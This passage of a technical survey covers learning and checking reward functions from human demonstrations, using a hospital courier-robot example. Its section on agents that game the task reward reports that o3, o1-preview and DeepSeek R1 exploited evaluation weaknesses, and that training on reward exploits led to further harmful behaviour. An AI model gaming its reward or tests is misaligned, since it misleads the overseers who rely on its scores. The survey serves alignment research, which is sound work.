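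In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) used 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic as human demonstrations. An adversarial reward predicted the next moves of ships left out of the training data much better than a linear reward did. A new agent trained on the frozen adversarial reward reached 59 per cent of its goals, more than one trained on the linear reward. But complete routes generated from the adversarial reward were 12 to 14 times too long, a flaw the prediction test did not reveal, while the linear reward produced the most realistic routes. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues attribute the failure only to the reward's nonlinear form, but one possible cause is a small positive reward per step, which would let an agent collect more reward by wandering.

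A learned reward can also work for newly trained agents. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to repair a stated reward that is partly wrong. New agents trained on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. In the blood-sugar task, however, performance got worse when the agent trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper advises training for the same number of steps as the repair used, which limits how hard the agent optimises.

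Language-model developers call this problem over-optimisation. Sun and van der Schaar explain it with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their example, people tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward learned from their choices is higher for longer answers, and a model can raise its score by padding its answers.

### Agents that game the task reward

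Better agents still exploit errors in R_env. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often language models that run code and edit files score well by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task. It cites a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that OpenAI's o3 behaved this way. Palisade Research reported similar behaviour by o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 when they played chess. All three models were trained to reason at length.

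The benchmark paper also cites evidence that models trained on low-stakes reward exploits later found new ones and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. Recordings of honest experts offer limited protection, since few of them will show an expert who could have fooled a scoring program.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

So far, R_env has counted as true and only R_val as uncertain. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence about what its designer wants. They assume that the designer chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environments where she tried it. The probability that she writes R_env, if her true reward has weights w, is

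P(R_env | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature counts of an agent trained on R_env in the environment where the designer tried it, so w·φ̃ is how well that agent does by the true reward. The parameter β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(w | R_env) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer could have written.

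The same stated reward can support different conclusions about the true reward, depending on where the designer tested it. Suppose the true penalty for passing sleeping patients is 0, 4 or 8, each equally likely at first, and β is 1. The designer could have written R_env as it stands or with a huge penalty for passing sleepers. If she tested the robot only in an empty wing, both versions would have produced the same trips, so her choice gives no evidence about the penalty and each value keeps a probability of one third. If she tested it beside the full ward, the robot crossed, and she left R_env alone, the probabilities of 0, 4 and 8 become 65, 33 and 1 per cent.

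Calculating Z(w) exactly is impractical because it requires solving a separate planning problem for every candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some candidates or use a shortcut based on maximum entropy IRL. In the shortcut, the agent computes how it would behave under R_env in the environment where the designer tried it, then treats this behaviour as β expert demonstrations. A designer could in principle pool these computed trips with the couriers' real ones and infer a single distribution over rewards.

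"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world. The designer's map had only a target to reach, dirt to walk on and grass to avoid. The robot then moved to maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava, to which the stated reward gave a weight of zero. A robot that took the reward literally would walk through lava if that was the quickest way. A robot that used inverse reward design treated the weight on lava as uncertain, because any weight would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's map, and cautious planning kept it out of the lava.

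Another version resembles the hospital's new corridor. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square on the designer's map. Lava was not on that map, and one sensor classified it as the target while the other classified it as grass. The literal robot went to the lava if it was closer than the target, whereas the cautious robot went to the target, which both sensors classified correctly.

The method also reduced visits to lava when the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when the designer wrote the reward in terms of a classifier's output. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to explain behaviour planned on classified squares with a linear reward on the raw measurements, and classification is not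 linear. These designers were simulated, and the method assumes that the true reward is linear in the features. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), relaxes the linearity assumption and requires only that approximate Bayesian inference over the true reward be feasible.

### Acting on the worst case

A distribution over rewards does not make the robot more cautious if it maximises the average reward. In the example of the new corridor, a robot that can detect sleeping patients could attribute the couriers' penalty of 6.94 to the ward itself, to the sleepers or partly to each. If it treats every split as equally likely, the average penalty for sleepers is 3.47. The corridor then scores 7 − 3.47 = 3.53, which is more than the detour's 2, so the robot takes it.

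Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample rewards from the distribution and plan for the worst of them. The worst one assigns the whole penalty to the sleepers, so the corridor scores 0.06 and the robot goes around it.

The robot can plan against the worst sampled reward for the whole trip or for each step separately. The stepwise version was much more robust in the lava tests, because no single sampled reward had to penalise every dangerous terrain. The robot also needs a baseline to compare rewards against, since shifting the features by a constant can change the worst-case choice. Using the average feature counts from the designer's map as the baseline worked best, possibly because the new maps were similar to it.

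Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If the new corridor had a carpet instead of beds, and no earlier building had carpets, the robot could not rule out a large penalty for carpets. It would go round every time and lose 5 points a trip. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

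### Combining two rewards that may both be wrong

If both rewards come from correct assumptions, combining them can only help. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources with different ambiguities narrow down the reward more together than either does alone. But they find that most kinds of data have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment.

Wrong assumptions can make the combination worse than either source alone. Suppose two sources give estimates of 0 and 6.94 for the penalty for crossing, each with an assumed standard error of 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate of 3.47 with a standard error of 0.35. The designer is then almost certain that the penalty is close to 3.47, a value neither source supports, and with that penalty the robot crosses the ward.

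Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that a conflict shows that at least one source is confidently wrong, so the agent should become less certain. They propose four criteria for the resulting distribution over rewards:

- It includes every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case errors affect features separately.
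- It includes intermediate trade-offs. If one source favours the cheapest flight and the other the shortest, the agent should also consider flights in between.
- Where the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, the distribution keeps that behaviour. The strong version of this criterion applies to each feature separately, and the weak version applies only when all the mixtures in the first criterion lead to the same behaviour.
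- It gives the two rewards' behaviours similar probability, so that a reward with larger numbers doesn't win for that reason.

Multitask inverse reward design (MIRD) combines the behaviour that the two rewards produce rather than the rewards themselves. It draws a random fraction b and simulates a set of trajectories, with a fraction b from an agent pursuing one reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the other. It then infers a reward from the set using maximum causal entropy IRL. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over rewards.

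In the original hospital, a robot trained on R_env crosses on 98.2 per cent of trips, and the couriers cross on 5 per cent. When the share b is one half, 52 per cent of trips in the mixed set include a crossing, and IRL gives a penalty of 3.94. Other values of b give penalties from 0 to 6.94. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents for all the feature-by-feature mixtures in the first criterion.

| Method | Keeps shared behaviour (strong) | Keeps shared behaviour (weak) | Feature-by-feature mixtures | Intermediate trade-offs | Balanced behaviour |
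|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bayes' rule with normal errors | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIRD | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adding the two rewards does badly partly because it produces a single reward with no measure of uncertainty. The sum can also favour a compromise that lacks something the behaviours favoured by each reward share. For example, the route through the ward and the detour might both pass a nurses' station, where staff can stop a faulty robot, while a side corridor does not. Either reward alone would keep the robot near the nurses, but their sum may send it down the side corridor.

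Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried the methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent could irreversibly turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. It avoided actions that would greatly reduce what it could still achieve under other rewards in the distribution.

When one reward strongly favoured cake and the other toast, with both mildly favouring pasta, MIRD made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible. MIRD-IF left the flour unused in case pasta was the right choice. Which behaviour is better depends on how much the designer trusts the two rewards. In another test, the reward for toast was 1 and the reward for cake ranged from 0.01 to 0.7. Adding the rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to choose toast just because its reward was larger, though they sometimes did nothing.

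MIRD also guarantees that an agent following any reward in its distribution does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would with the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is weak if one of them is terrible, and it does not help in the new corridor. R_env and the corrected reward both send the robot there, so MIRD's distribution strongly favours the corridor. MIRD-IF fails too, because neither reward has a weight penalising sleepers outside the ward for it to mix in. The evidence for both methods comes from a toy world with known dynamics, and each sampled reward requires a full run of IRL, which would take a lot of compute in a realistic environment.

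### Staying close to the experts or recording them again

The designer can also limit how far the robot departs from the couriers' behaviour by adding the divergence penalty used in language-model training, with weight κ. Suppose a policy that imitates the couriers takes the new corridor on one trip in a thousand, and the robot trains on R_env plus the learned correction. The robot then takes the corridor on 13 per cent of trips at κ = 1 and on 0.4 per cent at κ = 4. Without the penalty, it would take the corridor on every trip.

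However, the probability of one in a thousand is a guess, because no courier has faced the choice. If the imitation policy gave the corridor a probability of one in a hundred, the robot would take it on 61 per cent of trips at κ = 1. The penalty also discourages good new routes as much as bad ones.

Recording couriers where the robot now goes addresses the error directly. If couriers have the reward in the table's last column, they choose the detour over the new corridor about 87 per cent of the time. From 25 such choices, the designer could estimate the corridor's penalty with a standard error of about 0.6. The robot should take the detour if the penalty exceeds 5, so this estimate would usually be precise enough to choose the route. Recording takes experts' time, and the designer must first notice that the robot has gone somewhere new, preferably in a simulator. Correcting the reward may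 also send the robot to another unrecorded place, and the designer then has to repeat the process.

Recordings of other people may fill some of the gaps. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan et al., 2026) learns separate rewards for many agents who share an environment. It assumes that the agents' choices are different mixtures of a few common patterns, so an agent need not have visited every state as long as enough others have, and those others differ enough to reveal all the patterns. Recordings of porters and cleaners in the new corridor could help the designer predict what couriers would do there. In experiments, the method recovered rewards better than the alternatives did in states that an agent hadn't visited. But if couriers have a standard that porters and cleaners lack, pooling the recordings can't reveal how that standard applies in the corridor.

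### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the human and the robot as players in a cooperative game, whereas all the remedies above treat the human as someone the robot watches. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the human acts.

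The robot gains from learning θ and the human gains from teaching it, although neither is rewarded separately for this. In the new corridor, a robot that maximises average reward earns an expected 3.53 points per trip. Finding out first how much of the 6.94 applies to sleeping patients would raise this to 3.80. The gain is about 27 points over 100 trips, so the robot has good reason to use a few steps to ask.

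The paper's main theorem shows that any such game with |S| states and |Θ| possible rewards can be reduced, without any loss of return, to a problem for a single decision-maker with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The best pair of policies therefore needs only the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ, not the whole history. General games in which two players hold private information are exponentially harder to solve. The reduced problem can still be very difficult, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that existing methods for planning this way require a lot of computation.

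An example from the paper shows why expert behaviour isn't always the best teaching. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human expert acting alone would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

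Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert demonstrations with instructive ones in a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. The expert demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive ones visited several good areas. The robot did better on every measure when it learned from the instructive demonstrations.

The main objection is that the robot learns correctly only if its model of the human is right. If a courier takes a detour of 12 extra steps to teach the robot about sleeping patients, a robot that assumes ordinary noisy behaviour will infer a penalty that is too high. If the robot expects lessons and she is just doing her job, it will mistake her habits for lessons. The paper warns that people who know the system will not behave as it assumes. The theorem about the best pair of policies also assumes that someone can program both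 players to coordinate, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible.

If no θ on the robot's list of possible rewards includes a penalty for sleeping patients outside the ward, the courier cannot teach the robot that penalty. As she keeps demonstrating, the robot becomes more certain of a reward on the list that lacks the penalty, and so has less reason to ask.

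## Checking whether the trained agent keeps the experts' standards

A robot can score highly in training by exploiting an error in the reward, without keeping the couriers' standards, so the designer needs separate checks. It makes sense to start with checks that use existing recordings, before those that need a simulator or more of the couriers' time.

### Predicting trips held back from the learner

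Before inferring R_val, the designer sets aside some of the recorded trips. The designer then calculates how probable those trips are under the learned reward, usually as an average log-probability per trip, where closer to zero is better. If 95 per cent of the held-back trips are detours, the best possible score is −0.20, because the couriers' choices are partly random. Predicting each trip by coin toss gives a score of −0.69, and using R_env alone gives −3.82 at β = 1.

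A bad score means something in the model is wrong, perhaps the features or the assumed dynamics, but a wrong reward can still get a good score. For example, the hospital's three solutions all score −0.20, including the absurd one in which couriers enjoy walking. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) add in *STARC* that evaluating a reward on a test set shows only that it is accurate on similar data, and optimising the reward takes the agent away from such data.

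Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, found this gap in five small simulated worlds. Every method they tried predicted preferences between the demonstrated trajectories almost perfectly, but did worse in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The experiments used up to 2,048 demonstrations, but standard methods stopped improving at 128 for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks.

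The designer can make the check more demanding by choosing what to hold back. Holding back random trips mostly tests whether the reward has fitted noise. Holding back all of one courier's trips tests whether the couriers share a standard, and holding back a ward with a longer detour tests whether the reward has the right trade-off.

Robotics researchers sometimes compare paths instead of probabilities. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) reports the Hausdorff distance between a robot's path and a person's, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. A robot that cut across a corner of the ward and woke a patient would score better on this measure than one that took a different but harmless corridor.

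### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In a benchmark, the designer knows the true reward and can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because doubling a reward changes its values but not the behaviour it leads to, while a very small reward and its negative have almost equal values but lead to opposite behaviour.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose the EPIC distance, which ignores potential shaping and positive scale. It first replaces each reward R with

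C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping raises the potential of s by 5, the reward for leaving s falls by 5, but so does the average reward for leaving s. Subtracting that average cancels the change. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

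The measured distance between two rewards depends on the transitions used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze, called Mirage, that matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. An agent trained on Mirage did very badly, yet Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on a random agent's movements. Adding an expert's movements raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixed data reached the remote spot more often.

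A small EPIC distance bounds how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the bound is loose. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and all transitions equally likely in the comparison, the multiplier in the bound can reach 6.4 million. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC also evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate. For example, the random draws of S and S′ include jumps between distant rooms.

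The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues use the environment's dynamics. One version works as follows:

1. Average each reward over the possible outcomes of an action, then use the values of a fixed policy to remove shaping.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

STARC distances ignore S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's outcomes, while EPIC counts it as a difference. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. It sets upper and lower limits on the worst loss from optimising one reward instead of the other, relative to the range of possible returns. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

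Estimates of the distance between two rewards are less reliable in large environments. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

The scale of R_val should not be ignored when the designer plans to add it to R_env, because rescaling R_val has the same effect as changing λ. The designer should therefore compare the sums. Suppose a building has six wards that are equally often on the robot's way, and going round them adds 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 steps respectively. If we treat each ward as a single choice and halve the STARC distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, R_env alone is 0.52 from the correct sum, which is R_env plus a penalty of 6.94. The sum that counts steps twice is 0.38 from the correct sum.

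The hospital has no true reward to compare the learned one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a result is more likely to be right if several methods reach it. But the methods could all make the same error, such as attributing the couriers' penalty to the ward instead of to the sleeping patients.

### Building situations where the task and the standard conflict

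Next, the designer checks the trained robot's behaviour by varying how much it gains from breaking the standard and comparing its choices with the couriers'. The table shows how often each goes round as the detour gets longer, assuming the robots choose as noisily as the couriers (β = 1).

| Extra steps in the detour | Couriers who weigh steps against sleep | Couriers who keep a limit | Robot that counts steps twice | Robot with half the right penalty |
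|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 26% | 37% |
| 6 | 72% | 95% | 0.6% | 7% |
| 8 | 26% | 95% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 95% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 0.6% | 95% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A robot with the correct penalty would match the couriers who weigh steps against sleep. At 2 extra steps, even the robot that counts steps twice looks acceptable, so it would pass a test with only mild conflicts. The couriers' rates also have to come from real trips, and with 25 trips at 6 extra steps, the standard error of the rate is about 9 percentage points.

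A fully trained robot usually takes the better route every time. The two faulty robots then behave identically, because one's rewards (−2 per step and −6.94 per crossing) are exactly twice the other's (−1 and −3.47). Varying λ shows which fault a robot has. If its crossing penalty is half what it should be, the robot will take the detour at every ward once λ is high enough. If R_val already includes the step penalty, the robot will never take a detour that adds 8 steps or more, however high λ is.

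The designer can plot the average task return against the number of violations for each λ. In the building with six wards, a robot that always takes the better route gives these points:

| λ | Correct penalty: wards crossed | Correct penalty: average task return | Steps counted twice: wards crossed | Steps counted twice: average task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 5.67 | 5 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.00 | 5 | 5.67 |
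| 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 5.00 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −1.00 | 4 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −1.00 | 3 | 4.00 |

Couriers who weigh steps against sleep cross about three of the six wards on average and earn 3.9, which is close to the result for the robot with the correct penalty at λ = 0.5. The plot also shows when a robot breaks the standard in the wrong places. A robot that crossed the three wards that have short detours around them, and went around the other three, would also have three violations but would earn only 1.

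Such a test covers only the conflicts its designer thought to include. It would have missed the problem with beds in the new corridor unless the designer had put beds there.

### Changing the building and the task

An agent can behave well in one building with a learned reward that is wrong everywhere else. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns that C is better than B. The agent still goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

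A change in dynamics can have a similar effect. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards in a small grid. When moves are reliable, the agent walks along the middle row under either reward. When the agent sometimes slips, under one of the rewards it takes a row with lower reward to stay away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although a test with reliable moves would find no difference.

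The designer can test the trained robot's policy by moving the robot to the new building unchanged, or test the stored reward by using it to train a new robot there. Gleave and colleagues used the second method in a maze whose wall they had moved. In that maze, returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
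|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, so testing only those policies would have missed the fault. In the changed maze, an agent trained on a learned reward did better than one trained on the true reward. Returns therefore also depend on how well training went, so a low return doesn't prove the reward is wrong.

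Theorems about transfer can help the designer choose buildings that reveal more about the reward. Changing the task can reveal different faults. Suppose the hospital asks the robot to deliver medicine to a bedside inside the ward, four steps away, and lets it decline a job for 0 points. With a penalty of 6.94 for entering the ward, the delivery returns 10 − 4 − 6.94 = −0.94, so the robot declines. Couriers go in when a patient needs medicine. Their standard was to avoid disturbing people without a reason, but the recorded trips never distinguished that from avoiding the ward altogether.

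### Short tests that certify agreement

All these tests sample behaviour. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short test, like a driving test, that any robot can take. They call a policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, its expected return under the human's reward is at most ε below the best possible, and exactly aligned if this holds for ε = 0.

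Their strongest results assume that the robot always maximises some reward, and that this reward and the human's are weighted sums of the same known features. The tester must also know the human's reward. For each state, the tester lists every best action a and every worse action b. The robot is certain to be aligned if its weights w′ satisfy

w′ · (features after a − features after b) > 0

for every such pair, where the features are discounted totals under the human's best policy. The strict inequality excludes a reward of zero everywhere, which would allow any behaviour.

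The building with six wards gives six conditions, but four are redundant. The other two are that the robot prefers a detour of 6 extra steps to crossing, and prefers crossing to a detour of 8 extra steps. If a robot meets both, its penalty for crossing must be between 6 and 8 times its penalty per step, which gives the right route at all six wards. The robot that counts steps twice fails the first condition.

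The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask about:

- The reward's weights take one question.
- The reward in chosen states takes at most k questions for k features.
- The values of states and actions take at most k(d + 1) questions, where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.
- Preferences between random trajectories take a number that grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required.

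A tester who can only watch a robot's actions cannot certify exact alignment from any finite number of observations, because a robot that acts at random may choose correctly every time. With two possible actions per question, such a robot passes a ten-question test about once in 1,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing informative states for these tests. The resulting tests pass every exactly aligned robot, but they can also pass a misaligned one.

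They also prove that a tester who can build environments needs only two of them to certify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, even if the dynamics differ. But the tester must see the robot's complete policy in both, and the robot must maximise its reward perfectly. A neural network trained for a few million steps may not maximise its reward perfectly, and then its answers might not predict its behaviour.

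Brown and colleagues build the test from people's preferences between trajectories when those people can't write down their reward. In a driving simulation with a synthetic human, the best tests were 100 per cent accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. Accuracy here means agreement with a longer list of over 1,000 questions, not good driving. In a pilot study with real human preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

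A designer could instead generate requirements at random and test the robot on a sample. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies when passing such a sample implies meeting unseen requirements from the same source. Passing doesn't show that the source represents what people want, and the generated requirements may all miss the same situations. For example, if none of them involves a bed in a corridor, the test doesn't show how the robot behaves around one.

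### Having the agent explain its reward

Mahmud and colleagues let the demonstrator inspect the reward and correct it. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Learn a reward from ranked demonstrations.
2. For each of several chosen states, show the demonstrator the reward and how much each feature contributes to it.
3. If the demonstrator rejects an explanation, show explanations from two other rewards that fit the demonstrations, and ask which is closer to what they meant.
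4. Update the reward and return to step 2 until the demonstrator accepts every explanation.

In their example, a car learns from a driver who stops for people walking dogs. No dog appears alone in the recordings, so the car may learn to stop only when a person is present. An explanation that gives "dog" little weight reveals this before the car meets a stray. In the hospital, an explanation that attributes the whole 6.94 to the ward and none of it to sleeping patients would have revealed the error before anyone put beds in the corridor. This check works only if sleeping patients are among the robot's features.

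For a linear reward, the gradient with respect to the features is the list of weights, so one exact explanation from the demonstrator determines the reward. People find it easier to choose between two explanations, and about seven random pairs rule out 99 per cent of the candidate rewards on average. Gradient-based explanations gave the best predictions in four of the five worlds. Saliency maps, which show only the size of each contribution, showed that lava mattered but not whether it was good or bad.

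The method assumes that the demonstrator's feedback is accurate, but a courier may accept a plausible explanation without noticing a missing feature. For a neural network, each explanation also covers only one state.

### How few studies recorded people

Only six of the studies of moving agents described so far clearly learned from people's own behaviour. Abbeel and Ng recorded one of themselves driving in a simulator, Ziebart and colleagues recorded taxi drivers, and Scobee and Sastry recorded volunteers walking round an obstacle. Chen and colleagues used people's interventions, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used ship voyages, and *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* used paths that a person demonstrated. A few others, including Brown and colleagues, asked people to compare options.

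Most of the other studies used programs as experts, often trained on a reward the researchers knew, so the researchers could measure how far a learned reward was from the true one. With human experts, the designer has to rely more on conflict tests and on asking the experts about the results.

### Tracing a failed check to its cause

Several faults can produce the same symptom, so the last column gives a way to confirm the likely cause.

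| Symptom | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot abandons the detour too early, and no λ makes it accept a longer one than the couriers would | R_val already includes the task | Infer a correction with R_env held fixed and see whether the fault disappears |
| The robot abandons the detour too early or too late, but some λ matches the couriers at every length | Wrong scale, perhaps from a wrong β | Multiply R_val by a constant and see whether the best λ shifts to compensate |
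| The robot's errors cluster at certain hours or places, though the listed features are the same | Missing feature | Add the suspected feature and predict the held-back trips again |
| R_val predicts held-back trips well, but different methods infer very different penalties | The experts faced no conflicts, or only conflicts of one size | Record trips with longer and shorter detours |
| The couriers' rate stays flat as the detour lengthens, while the robot's falls | The standard is a limit, and the designer learned a price | Check whether couriers still prefer the shorter of two harmless routes |
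| The robot's score is far above that of any expert trip, on routes that no expert used | Exploitation of an error in either reward | Ask the couriers to judge those routes |
| The original policy behaves well, but new agents trained on the same reward don't | The learned reward is accurate only near the original policy | Train several new agents, to rule out one unlucky run |
| Behaviour is right in the old building and wrong in a new one | The reward is attached to the wrong feature or action | Record the same couriers in the new building |
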